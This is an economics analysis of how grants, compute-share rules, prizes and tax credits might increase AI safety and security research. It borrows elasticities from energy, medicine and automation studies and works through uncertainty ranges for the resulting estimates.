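Even accurately labeled safety research can make models more capable, which complicates rules that fix its share of computing power. Gan tested fixed shares under 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety work did not advance capabilities, a share chosen in advance raised the assumed probability of catastrophe by at most 0.3 percentage points compared with the best choice. When safety work did advance capabilities, the gap reached 5.9 points in one of the main cases. A regulator would therefore gain more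 from learning which safety projects also speed up capability research than from learning exactly how productive safety research is.

A narrow definition of safety research would make relabeling harder. For example, a regulator could count only projects that the laboratory registers in advance and describes publicly, and let outside researchers challenge doubtful entries. But the laboratory would then have a reason to choose projects that fit the definition over more valuable ones that do not, and publishing some security research would help attackers.

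The share of computing power that serves customers is easier to check than the share spent on safety, because sales to outside customers produce bills and contracts, and cloud providers can often tell whether a job trains a model or runs one. But in Gan's model, setting a minimum only for the customer share would slow safety learning.

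## Whether an elasticity measured in one field holds in another

Nobody has measured how alignment or security research responds to funding, prices or regulation, so forecasts have to use elasticities from other fields. Skeptics doubt that these are very informative for this purpose.

### The skeptic's case

An elasticity summarizes how particular people behaved in a particular market. In Acemoglu's model, it depends on how easily customers can replace one technology with another and on how strongly past advances in a field help later ones. No economist seems to have estimated either for AI. A driver can buy a hybrid instead of an ordinary car at a known extra cost, but it is much less clear whether companies would accept a less capable AI model because it is safer.

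Institutions also differ between fields. The NIH has permanent review committees and a large pool of applicants who know its rules, while AI safety has perhaps 60 grantmakers. Elasticities can differ widely even between fields with good data. Using Acemoglu's long-run figure for medical research to predict the response of car patents would have been wrong by a factor of about 17, so it is reasonable to doubt that either figure would do better for alignment.

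Economists would also have few chances to correct a bad forecast for AI research. By the time they could tell how researchers reacted to a new program, the technology and the job market might have changed so much that their findings no longer applied.

An elasticity borrowed from another field is useful if its error is smaller than that of the guess a funder would otherwise make. Funders who ignore elasticities and judge each project on its merits still make such a guess. A government that spends $100 million on alignment expects some result, and one that spends nothing assumes that the result would be too small to matter. The likely size of the error therefore matters more than whether the fields are alike.

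### Four sources of error

An elasticity links one specific cause to one specific effect, and a forecast for AI usually changes both. The car studies relate patents to gasoline prices, while a safety funder wants to know how grants affect papers or methods that work. *Guidance to Enhance the Validity and Credibility of Environmental Benefit Transfers* describes a similar problem in applying economic values from one place to another. The same increase in a whale population has a different value for Arctic communities that hunt whales for food than for tourists who watch them, so a figure from one group probably can't be used for the other.

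Gasoline prices changed the whole market for efficient cars, but a grant may change only a small part of what a researcher gains from her work. Suppose grants provide a fifth of the reward for doing alignment research, and company salaries and reputation provide the rest. Doubling the grants then raises the reward by 20%. With the elasticity of 1.14 for automation, alignment research would grow by about 23%. Applying 1.14 directly to the grant budget would instead forecast growth of 120%.

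The size of the change causes a different kind of error. Most studies observe modest changes in prices or budgets, but AI safety funding could double within a year or two. Two formulas can agree about small changes and disagree badly about large ones. One is the constant-elasticity formula with the NIH figure of 0.44. The other assumes that a shortage of people limits the field to 1.79 times its present size, however much money arrives:

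new research ÷ old research = 1.79 × b ÷ (b + 0.79), where b is the new budget divided by the old one

| Budget | Growth with a constant elasticity | Growth with a limit on people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% larger | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Twice as large | 36% | 28% |
| Ten times as large | 175% | 66% |

Researchers could not distinguish these formulas by studying a 10% change. The error can also go the other way, because a new laboratory may need a minimum number of people and computers before it produces anything. A large grant would then achieve a great deal even though small ones achieve little.

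Forecasts based on percentage changes in funding become unreliable when a field is very small. The 2026 database of AI safety funding lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, a topic with 657 preprints in 2025. If that were the topic's whole budget, another $10 million would multiply it by 11, and an elasticity of 0.44 would predict about 1,230 more preprints, at roughly $8,000 each. If companies and universities were already spending another $50 million on interpretability, the forecast for the same grant would be only about 54 more preprints, at roughly $185,000 each. For a small field, a forecaster should also estimate the cost of each additional researcher or paper and reject the forecast if that cost is implausibly low.

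Published estimates may also be too large even for the field they come from. Collins, in *Generalisability*, describes DellaVigna and Linos's study of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter. In 126 trials by two American "nudge units", nudges raised the share of people who took up an offer by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by trials too small to measure the effect precisely.

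Acemoglu's automation estimate is 0.87, with a standard error of 0.31. If the true elasticity were 0.5 and journals accepted only statistically significant results, an estimate with that standard error would have to exceed about 0.61 to be published. Every published estimate would then be too high, and the average would be about 0.82. There is no evidence that Acemoglu's figure arose this way, but the NIH estimate and his ten-year estimate for cars are even less precise, so selection could have inflated them more.

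### How far results of the same program vary

In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2019), the economist Eva Vivalt studied how well one evaluation of an aid program predicts another. She used 635 evaluations of 20 types of program in developing countries, 474 of them randomized trials, and grouped studies that measured the same effect of the same type of program, such as the effect of school meals on test scores. Overall, only about 9% of the variation within groups came from studying a limited sample of people. The rest came from true differences between settings, which larger samples would not have removed.

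For the median group, predictions from the existing studies had a 67% chance of being right about whether the program's effect in another study would be positive or negative, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error in predicting the effect's size was 2.15 times the average effect. The figures in her 2020 article were somewhat worse, at 61% and about 2.49 times, according to Collins. Predictions were right at least 90% of the time for only a few combinations of program and outcome, such as bed nets and malaria. For microfinance and financial literacy training, they were barely better than chance for most outcomes.

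Vivalt's earlier, less technical *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us* sounds more hopeful. It reported a median gap of just under 50% between one study's result and the average for its group, and a mean gap of about 80%. The calculation behind the 2.15 figure squares the errors, which gives the largest ones extra weight, and its result becomes very large when a program's average effect is close to zero.

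The direction of an effect should be easier to forecast for research incentives than for microfinance. Whether microfinance helps poor families at all is an open question, but people usually do more of something when it pays more, and the energy, automation and car studies found this. Vivalt's results are therefore mainly a reason to doubt forecasts of an effect's size. She also found little sign of selective publication in her data, particularly among randomized trials, but most innovation elasticities come from natural experiments and statistical comparisons, where she found more bias.

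Government-run programs had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, by about 0.06 standard deviations, and larger projects had smaller effects. Vivalt (2020) reports that the gap for government programs remains after she accounts for sample size. A pilot run by a small foundation that knows every alignment researcher could likewise overstate how well a national program would work.

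Economists disagree about how well results carry over from one setting to another. According to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, the economist Rachel Glennerster thinks they carry over much better than Vivalt does, and doubts Vivalt's way of measuring the problem. Glennerster puts more weight on understanding why a program works. Vivalt replied that she favors any model that predicts better, but suspects that small details of implementation often matter more than the underlying mechanism, though she called this unproven. In her data, a result from Kenya did not predict other results from Kenya very well. The Air Force competitions support her suspicion, because the same agency got very different results from open and narrow topics. The design of a safety grant may matter as much as the difference between AI and medicine.

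### What happens when economists check a borrowed value

Environmental economists borrow numbers routinely. A US agency that wants to regulate water pollution has to estimate what cleaner water is worth, and it rarely has time to survey the people affected. It usually takes a value from an earlier study of another place, a method called benefit transfer. Researchers test the method by carrying out an original study at the new site as well and calculating the error:

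error = |borrowed value ÷ value measured at the new site − 1| × 100%

Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, collected 1,071 such errors from 31 studies. The median error was 39%. Slides on the study give a mean of 172% and a maximum of 7,496%. The mean is higher than the median partly because an overestimate can be wrong by more than 100%, while an underestimate can't. Without the most extreme 14% of cases, the median was 33% and the mean 42%. By comparison, appraisers of commercial property, who also infer a price from similar sales, were wrong by an average of 11%.

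Applying one country's estimate to another gave similar errors. Ready, Navrud and colleagues, in *Benefit transfer in Europe*, asked people in five countries what they would pay to avoid illnesses linked to air and water quality. The average error was 38%, and measurable differences between the people in each country did not explain why their answers differed.

The median error in the tested transfers was 39%. If the NIH elasticity of 0.44 were off by that much for AI, the true figure would be about 0.32 or 0.72, and doubling a budget would raise research by about 25% or 65% instead of 36%.

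The error for AI is probably larger than tests of benefit transfer find. Researchers who run these tests often design both studies together, with the same questions and methods, and compare similar sites, such as two lakes. Nobody can do this when applying an estimate from drug patents to alignment papers. The two studies in a test can also share a bias, so they may agree even though both are wrong.

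Kaul and colleagues found smaller errors when economists transferred a whole equation and filled in the conditions at the new site than when they transferred a single number. Combining several studies also tended to reduce errors. A forecaster could therefore use Acemoglu's equation with AI's own figures for the existing stock of safety and capability research, rather than copying 1.14 from automation. The starting point would then be right, though the path dependence and responsiveness would still come from other fields.

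### How to widen a range

A published range usually describes uncertainty about the average effect in the places that economists studied. A forecast for a new field also has to allow for how much fields differ. Vivalt argues for using the true variation between settings, which statisticians write as τ², to predict how a program will do somewhere else. The calculation combines two standard deviations:

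spread for a new field = √(spread between fields² + uncertainty of the average²)

Suppose three fields have elasticities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, figures chosen only for illustration. Elasticities are usually positive and differ by multiples, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms. The average of the logarithms corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, their standard deviation is 0.69, and the standard error of the average is 0.40. The 95% range for the average elasticity is 0.23 to 1.1. For a fourth field, combining the variation between fields with the uncertainty in the average gives a standard deviation of 0.80 and a 95% range of 0.10 to 2.4. Doubling that field's budget would therefore raise research by between 7% and about 430%.

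Even that range is too narrow, because three fields give a poor idea of how much fields vary. The standard small-sample correction widens it to run from about 0.02 to about 16, which rules out almost nothing. Estimates from so few fields can't determine the range for AI, so a forecaster has to add outside knowledge. She could ask, for example, whether the field could hire as many people as the top of the range implies. According to the discussion of Vivalt's work, the average of many experts' guesses also predicts trial results fairly well, so a survey asking AI researchers what would make them change topic might narrow the range cheaply.

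If published estimates tend to be too high, the forecast should have a lower midpoint as well as a wider range, because widening the range around an inflated number leaves the forecast too optimistic.

Elasticities from other fields would remain useful even after someone measured the elasticity in AI. Suppose the first AI study found an elasticity of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.6, while elasticities in other fields had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The formula in Vivalt's slides would give the AI result and the mean of the other fields equal weight, so the best estimate for AI would be 1.0. A more precise AI study would get more weight.

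### Features of AI that would change the number

Some differences between AI and the measured fields have effects whose direction is predictable. The table gives the likely effect of each on how much safety research a larger budget would produce within a few years. The directions are judgments, and nobody has measured the size of the effects.

| Feature of AI | Effect on the elasticity | Reason |
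|---|---|---|
| Fast copying of ideas | Up | Other groups can use a funded method within weeks, while drug companies often took over ten years to build on NIH research |
| Overlap between safety and capability work | Up | Capability researchers already have most of the skills and software they need to switch |
| Very large private budgets | Down | AI companies can outbid a grant for the same people and computing power |
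| Little time for slow responses | Down | Students who choose the subject today will start work too late to count |
| Research done by AI | Up | Money can buy computing power faster than it can train researchers |

Two of these effects depend on the policy or the funder's goal. Fast copying makes a grant more productive, but it weakens a market incentive, because a company that pays for a new safety method soon sees its rivals use it. Overlap with capability research makes it easier to recruit people, but some of what they discover will speed up that research. A funder who wants to raise the ratio of safety to capability research should therefore expect less from overlap than one who wants more safety papers.

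A short deadline reduces the elasticity that applies. If a field closes a fifth of the remaining gap to its full response each year, it completes about 49% of that response in three years, so a long-run elasticity of 1 would act like one of about 0.5.

Together, the five features could raise or lower the elasticity. In the next few years, competition for people probably matters most, which would make the response of human researchers smaller than the estimates from medicine. Research done by AI could reverse this if people can check its results quickly enough.

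### How Jones deals with unknown effectiveness

Economists who model AI have had to assume a number for what safety spending achieves. Gan set the response to one half. Another approach is to try nearly every possible value and see which conclusions hold.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took this approach. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much of its income a society should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. In his model, the risk arrives once, after about ten years. Part of it is beyond anyone's power to remove, and spending reduces the rest with diminishing returns:

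remaining risk = unremovable risk + removable risk × e^(−α × spending)

To choose α, Jones asked what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if a country spent a year's income on the problem. His central value for that fraction is half, and in his simulations he drew it evenly from 0 to 99%. He also varied the total risk from 0 to 2% and the removable share from 0 to 100%. He valued a life at $5 million to $15 million, a range around the $10 million US agencies commonly use.

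Across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about 33%. The next table shows how the result varies when Jones changes one central assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending per year, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Central case: 1% risk, half of it removable | 15.8% |
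| A year's income removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's income removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

The case for large spending therefore doesn't depend on a high risk, concern for future generations or an exact figure for effectiveness. The recommended budget is smaller if spending is very effective than if it is moderately effective, because less money is enough.

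By Jones's approximate rule, spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness, multiplied by the number of years and by what people would pay to remove the removable risk, exceeds 1. In the central case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. Jones also treats every level of effectiveness as equally likely, which affects the share of simulations with no spending. Someone who thought that money would probably achieve very little would get zero much more often. In the formula, spending can never increase the risk, although a badly chosen safety program could do so by speeding up capability research.

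Jones's figures also suggest that the recommended amounts may be too high. In the central case, Americans would give up 15.8% of their income every year for ten years, or about $134,000 each at his figure of $85,000 per person. The risk would fall from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cost appears to be four times the benefit because the model weighs the value of a life against one year of lost consumption instead of ten. If all ten years counted, the best spending in the central case would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only at a risk above roughly 2.4%. Spending could still be justified, since AI researchers in a survey that Jones cites gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the case for it would depend much more on the size of the risk than Jones's results imply.

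Other economists have mostly questioned the assumptions. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the paper "admirably bold" and its analysis transparent, but said the underlying numbers were hugely uncertain. He also argued against abandoning important problems for lack of data. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds the central conclusion hard to dispute but notes that Jones does not say who would do the spending. She suggests extending the model to national governments that each act for their own citizens. Each would then have a reason to spend too little, because other countries would also benefit from safer technology.

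In *I think we will be ok*, Gans reports that Chevalier also inferred a value of life from what society spends on protection against asteroids, and got about $750,000. With that value, the product in Jones's rule falls from 3 to about 0.2, and optimal spending in the central case is zero. Jones could answer that societies may also spend too little on asteroids. Gans thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development sharply, which he considers unlikely because AI is so valuable. If he is right, the effectiveness of research funding would be close to zero.

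Like Jones, Growiec and Prettner find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a small chance of catastrophe justifies very large spending on safety. They also find that in some cases people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

Jones's measure of effectiveness covers two steps, turning money into research and turning research into lower risk. Elasticities from energy, medicine and defense bear only on the first step, and they suggest that it would be slow at the scale he proposes. Gilson (2026), in an article about Jones's work, puts 1% of US national income at more than $310 billion a year. At $400,000 per person, that would pay for about 775,000 researchers, some 700 times the number in the 2025 count of the AI safety field. Jones's main precedent is the 4% of national income that the United States lost during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of that loss came from people staying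 at home and businesses closing, which required no scarce experts, so it does not show that a country could hire so many researchers. A safety budget of 1% of national income would have to pay mostly for other things, such as computing power, better-protected data centers or a slower pace of AI development.

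## A worked estimate of the growth that funding, prizes and rules could add

No published study seems to have used the measured elasticities to estimate how much AI safety research could grow. A few economists and researchers have done parts of the calculation with numbers they chose themselves. This section describes their attempts and then gives an original estimate. The estimate's inputs come from studies of energy, medicine and automation where possible, and the ranges around them are judgments.

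### The closest published attempts

On funding, Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how quickly donors should spend their money to make advanced AI go well. Their donors can buy influence over AI developers or research, which includes safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. If old results never lose their value, the formula for research in their main case is:

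research added per year = (spending per year)^0.3

Doubling the spending therefore adds research 23% faster. The exponent's 90% range is 0.1 to 0.6, which corresponds to increases of 7% to 52%. Cook supplied these numbers and wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. He suggested that citations, or readers' votes on an online forum for alignment research, could help measure the exponent.

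In Cook and Corlouer's model, a tenfold increase in the donors' starting capital raises the probability of success, discounted for other risks, from 0.32 to 0.67. They expect the model's biggest weakness to be that it handles research the donors do not pay for poorly. That weakness is serious because about 85% of the growth in safety papers at the main conferences had no visible link to dedicated safety organizations or funders.

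On rules, Gan's estimate goes furthest, linking a laboratory's computing power to the probability of catastrophe. In that model, a month of safety work with 5% of the computing power lowers all later danger by about 8%, and doubling that share raises the reduction to about 10%. The 8% is based on a judgment about what a pause would achieve, and a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), describes the productivity of safety research as a number "that nobody knows". Jensen and colleagues' model includes a similar parameter, the "compute elasticity of safety", which measures how strongly safety progress responds to extra computing power.

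Other researchers have estimated the value of individual programs, including a prize contest and a workshop, in quality-adjusted years of research. These estimates help a funder choose between programs but do not measure how much the whole field would grow.

### Doubling the money, step by step

1. **Baseline.** The 2025 staff count gives about 600 technical safety researchers, and the curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year. Without any new program, the field would have 600 × 1.21³, or about 1,063 researchers, in 2028.
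2. **Size of the program.** Suppose that a program doubles the money behind safety research and keeps it at twice its old path. The ratio of new to old incentive is then 2.
3. **Response.** Raising 2 to the power of the elasticity gives the eventual increase. Elasticities of 0.11, 0.5 and 1.14 give 8%, 41% and 120% more research.
4. **Yearly growth.** If the whole increase arrives over three years, yearly growth is 1.21 × 2^(elasticity ÷ 3) − 1. The three elasticities give 24%, 36% and 57%, after which growth returns to 21%.
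5. **Additionality.** Suppose that 70% of the new money adds to the field's total. The budget then grows by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.
6. **Gradual response.** At the previous section's pace of a fifth of the remaining gap each year, the field completes 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of its response in three years.

One formula covers all six steps:

research with the program ÷ baseline research = (1 + a × (b − 1))^(ε × g)

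Here b is the new budget divided by the old one, a is the share of the new money that is additional, ε is the elasticity, and g is the fraction of the response that is complete. The formula applies additionality to the money rather than the results, to avoid double-counting losses that the elasticities already reflect.

| Elasticity | View it represents | Increase by 2028, steps 1 to 4 | Yearly growth | Increase by 2028, all six steps | Yearly growth |
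|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Researchers are scarce and specialized | 8% | 24% | 3% | 22% |
| 0.5 | Public money draws in more research | 41% | 36% | 14% | 26% |
| 1.14 | Research follows prices and markets | 120% | 57% | 34% | 34% |

Acemoglu estimated the highest of these elasticities, for automation patents, and the lowest, 0.11, for medical research. The 0.11 measures a response to need rather than money, but it can still represent the view that researchers are scarce, because Myers found a similarly weak response to grant money. The 0.5 in the middle row is an illustrative midpoint, within the range of 0.31 to 0.59 that Azoulay and colleagues found for health grants and private patents.

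With the middle elasticity, the field would have about 1,500 researchers in 2028 if the full response arrived in time, and about 1,210 with the two allowances. The rest of the response would come later if the money continued. If the effects of grants fade after four to five years, as Myers wrote in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a program that stopped in 2028 could lose much of its gain by the early 2030s.

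### Combining the uncertain inputs

Each row of the table is based on one view of how researchers behave. A forecaster who is unsure can instead give each input a middle value and a range, then combine the inputs. It helps to treat each input as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The input is then as likely to be less than half its middle value as more than twice that value.

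Taking the logarithm of the formula turns it into a product:

ln(research with the program ÷ baseline research) = ε × g × ln(1 + a × (b − 1))

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so if the three factors are independent, the variances (squared standard deviations) of their logarithms add up to the variance of the product's logarithm. For each input, the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(top of the 90% range ÷ middle value) ÷ 1.645, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its center.

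| Input | Middle value | 90% range | Variance of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity (ε) | 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.6 | 0.71 |
| Part of the response complete after three years (g) | 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Logarithm of the budget's real growth | 0.53 | 0.41 to 0.69 | 0.03 |

The middle elasticity is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because journals may favor large estimates. Its range covers the estimates for medicine and automation, and is about as wide as the spread that the previous section calculated for a field nobody has measured. The range in the last row corresponds to between 50% and 100% of the new money being additional, with 70% as the middle value.

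The middle values multiply to about 0.104, and e^0.104 is about 1.11, so the central estimate is 11% more research after three years. The variances add up to 0.82, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.9. The 90% range for the product therefore runs from 0.104 divided by 4.4 to 0.104 multiplied by 4.4, or about 0.023 to 0.46. This means that doubling the money would add between 2% and 58% more research by 2028.

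That is 116 researchers on top of the 1,063 in the baseline, with a range of 25 to about 620. Yearly growth would rise from 21% to about 25%, with a range of 22% to 41%.

Cook and Corlouer's central estimate is higher, at 23%, because their model doesn't account for delay or for new money replacing money that would have been spent anyway. Without those two allowances, the elasticity of 0.4 would give 32%. Their range is narrower at the top because they put only a 5% chance on an exponent above 0.6, while studies of car and automation patents found elasticities above 1. But those studies measured responses to prices and demographic change, so a donor who gives grants has less reason to expect elasticities that high.

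The inputs may not be independent. In Acemoglu's and Donald's models, path dependence makes a large response slow, so a high elasticity would probably go with a low value of g. If the logarithms of the two have a correlation of −0.5, the range narrows to between 3% and 44%, and the central estimate stays at 11%.

The implied cost per added researcher is less reassuring. At $400,000 per researcher, the baseline field in 2028 would cost about $425 million a year, so doubling the budget would take another $425 million. If that added 116 researchers, each would cost about $3.7 million. At the low end of the range for added researchers, each would cost about $17 million. At the high end, each would cost about $690,000, which a large AI company might well pay.

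Funders would not spend $17 million a year to add one researcher. They would hold the money back, as Open Philanthropy did when it found few excellent projects to fund, or spend it on computing power. Either the budget would not double, or research would grow without adding researchers. The low end is therefore a reasonable caution about how much money can increase the number of researchers, but a poor prediction of how donors would behave. A smaller program would avoid some of this waste, because each additional researcher costs more than the one before.

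### Which input moves the answer most

The elasticity accounts for about 87% of the variance. The next table shows the results of moving one input at a time to either end of its range, with the others at their middle values.

| Input | Increase at the low end | Increase at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity, 0.1 or 1.6 | 3% | 51% |
| Part of the response complete, 31% or 78% | 7% | 18% |
| Additional share of the money, 50% or 100% | 8% | 14% |

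Knowing the speed and the additionality exactly would barely narrow the range, from 2–58% to 3–51%. Knowing the elasticity to within a factor of 1.5 would narrow it to about 5–23%, even with the other two inputs as uncertain as they are now.

Additionality has a small effect here partly because it can't exceed 100%, which limits its range. It would matter more in a program that mostly paid companies for work they already do. If only a tenth of the money were additional, the central estimate would fall from 11% to about 2%.

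The baseline determines whether anyone could detect the effect of doubling the money, though it does not change the percentage that doubling adds. The central estimate of growth with the program is 25%, which lies between the two estimates of growth without it, 21% and 26%. An evaluator who used 26% as the baseline would conclude that doubling the money had done nothing.

An undercount of researchers would make the growth estimate too high. One reader of the count suggested the field might have had 1,200 technical researchers in 2025. In that case, a program designed to double the budget of 600 people would raise the actual budget by only half. Assuming 70% of the money is additional, the central estimate would fall from 11% to about 6%.

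### The same program measured in papers

The number of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences doubled from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025, the slowest growth in any full year since 2022. If it kept doubling every year, there would be about 5,950 in 2028. The conferences have grown by about 27% a year since 2021, and if that also continued, safety papers would make up nearly a quarter of all accepted papers in 2028. That seems high, so growth in safety papers will probably slow.

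With this baseline, the elasticities of 0.11, 0.5 and 1.14 give yearly growth of 105%, 124% and 160% if the full response arrives within three years. In the central estimate, which includes all the allowances, the program would raise growth from 100% to about 107% a year and add about 650 papers in 2028. It would account for 11% of all the growth between 2025 and 2028, compared with 20% in the staff calculation.

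Even the estimate of 650 extra papers is probably too high. It assumes that the program doubles all the money behind safety papers, but only about 16% of the papers from 2026 had a visible link to a safety organization or funder. If safety donors pay for 16% of the work and double their grants, total money rises by 16%, or by 11% after the allowance for additionality. The formula then gives 2% more papers, or about 120 in 2028. A funder would find it almost impossible to tell from the number of conference papers whether the program had worked.

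The calculation also omits the step from researchers to papers, which could lower the figure, and the influence of grants on researchers who did not receive them, which could raise it.

### What a rule could add

A rule can shift computing power to safety research without waiting for new researchers to be trained. Suppose a government requires AI companies to double the share of computing power they devote to safety. If safety learning grew with the square root of computing power, it would speed up by 41%. In Gan's formula, only half of the learning depends on dedicated computing power, so the gain is 21%. If companies met 30% of the required increase by relabeling existing work, the real share would rise by a factor of 1.7 and the gain would be 15%.

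The central estimate is 15%, with a 90% range of 5% to 56%. The range is wide because nobody has measured the response. Gan's assumptions imply an elasticity of about 0.27, and the range comes from varying that by a factor of 3 either way, from 0.09 to 0.81, and varying the share of the increase that is real from half to all.

This 15% is not directly comparable with the 11% for funding, because the 11% counts researchers in the whole field, while the rule speeds up learning only inside the companies it covers. If those companies did half of all alignment research, the whole field would gain about 8%. The rule would cost the government little, but customers would get less computing power or capability research would slow down. The extra computing power would be of limited use if the companies' safety researchers had no time to design experiments for it.

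The effect of liability depends on how companies respond to the cost of accidents. The formula for safety costs in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* implies, after simplification, that when the cost of each accident doubles, a company buys 59% more safety data and accidents fall by 21%. That result applies to a company training a model for its own product. The paper assumes that data from the provider of the general model are less effective because they are less relevant to each customer's task, so it raises the provider's amount of data to a power below 1.

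If this power is one half and the provider does all the safety training and pays for the accidents, doubling the cost of accidents would lead the provider to buy 74% more data but would reduce accidents by only 13%. A forecast based on spending would make the rule for providers look more successful, although it prevented fewer accidents.

### What a prize could add

An elasticity does not describe a prize well, because a new prize has no earlier amount to compare it with. The nearest substitute is the dollar value of private effort per dollar of prize money. This ratio was about one in the AI Cyber Challenge, based on an illustrative guess at staff costs, and at least ten in the X Prize for spaceflight. Teams in the later Google Lunar XPRIZE spent more than $420 million in total, although the prize expired without a winner.

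A contest for defensive tools with $30 million in prizes, about the size of the AI Cyber Challenge, would draw 75 person-years of work if entrants put in one dollar of effort per prize dollar and a person-year costs $400,000. Ready-made tools could already handle roughly half of the flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge, so we assume that half of this work would have happened anyway. The contest would then add about 38 person-years, at about $800,000 each.

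The 90% range is again wide, from about 7 to 220 person-years, if effort per prize dollar could be five times higher or lower and anywhere from a quarter to all of that effort could be additional. The range for effort per dollar excludes the spaceflight prize, which was unusually glamorous.

This makes prizes look far cheaper than the $3.7 million per researcher in the funding case, but a $30 million contest is too small to raise pay across the software industry, and much of its work comes from security engineers who already have the skills. A prize program ten times as large would have to attract people who find the work harder to take up, and it would face the same shortage as a large grant program.

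Prizes also need a clear test. *AI safety prizes* proposes a purchase commitment for devices that would let a data center run AI models but not train new ones. A funder could state the required cost and quality in advance. The essay argues that prizes would probably work for hardware security and cybersecurity too, but that a solution to alignment would probably be too hard to specify in enough detail. For alignment, it suggests a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars that a diverse panel of safety researchers would award.

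Such a prize might attract little work for its size. If researchers thought there was a 1% chance that anybody would win the $2 billion, the prize would be worth $20 million to all of them together. Teams interested only in the money would together spend no more than that, enough for about 50 person-years of work. The sponsor's expected cost would also be $20 million, so the offer would not be wasteful. Prestige could attract more work, as it did for farm machinery.

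### Alignment, security and defensive tools compared

The percentage growth that a given sum produces depends on how much a field already spends. For alignment, 600 researchers at $400,000 each give a base of $240 million a year. The count includes a few security researchers, but they make little difference. AI security has a large commercial base, because companies that sell protection and companies that need it both pay for research. Nobody seems to publish the total, so this estimate uses $1 billion a year as an illustration.

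An extra $100 million a year raises alignment funding by 42% and security funding by 10%. In security, the money is more likely to go to work that companies had already planned, so suppose that only 50% of it is additional, compared with 70% in alignment. The formula then gives 5% more alignment research and 1% more security research after three years, or roughly $12 million and $10 million of extra research a year. The percentage is smaller for security mainly because its funding base is four times as large.

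The 2025 staff list includes 21 people at specialist security organizations. Treating them as the whole field would give a base of about $8 million a year and a forecast that $100 million adds 46% to security research.

| | Alignment | AI security | Defensive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed base | $240 million a year | $1 billion a year | No usable figure |
| Extra grants of $100 million a year, after three years | 5% more research (1% to 25%) | 1% more research (0.2% to 5%) | About $8 million to $10 million more research a year |
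| Rules | Safety's share of computing power doubles: learning 15% faster in the companies covered (5% to 56%) | The cost of each breach doubles: 59% more spending on prevention (41% to 74%) | The paying market doubles: 32% to 150% more products in testing |
| Prizes | $2 billion with a 1% chance of a winner: at most about 50 person-years | Similar to defensive tools where a computer can judge the entries | $30 million: about 38 person-years (7 to 220) |

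The security figure for rules can apply the elasticity of 0.67 to breaches as well as safety costs because the two have the same formula. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* notes that its formula for safety costs is mathematically identical to one that Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for the risk of security breaches. The range of 41% to 74% comes from varying how easily extra spending prevents breaches, and it does not account for breaches that regulators miss. Much of the additional spending would go to routine protection rather than research.

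For defensive tools, the range for rules uses two elasticities, about 0.4 and 1.3, which fit Finkelstein's vaccine results under different assumptions about how much the market grew. Because the range reflects two readings of one study, it is not a 90% range like the others. The figure for grants assumes that half of the money is additional, as in security, and that the existing base is at least $100 million a year. Above that level, the estimated gain in dollars barely depends on the base.

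A tax credit may suit security better than grants because it reaches the companies that already do most of the research. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to adopt a 25% credit for AI security research and responsible development. Companies would qualify only if they spent more on AI security research than in the previous year, and they would have to publish their findings.

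Bloom and colleagues report an elasticity of about 1 for tax relief, which implies that a 25% cut in the cost of research eventually raises the amount done by a third (1 ÷ 0.75). If companies were already doing $1 billion of research, they would do $333 million more, and the government would give up $333 million in tax. After three years, with about half of the response complete, research would be 15% higher. The government would then be giving up about $290 million for $150 million of additional research, still a far better return than the grants in the table give.

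The requirement to exceed last year's spending should improve additionality among companies whose budgets are flat, but it would do little where spending is already rising. A company whose security research budget grows by 20% a year would qualify without changing its plans and collect the credit on the whole budget. Congress could instead pay the credit only on the increase, which would cut the cost on $1.2 billion of spending from $300 million to $50 million. But every extra dollar spent this year would then raise next year's threshold, so a company that expected to keep growing would gain little from spending more.
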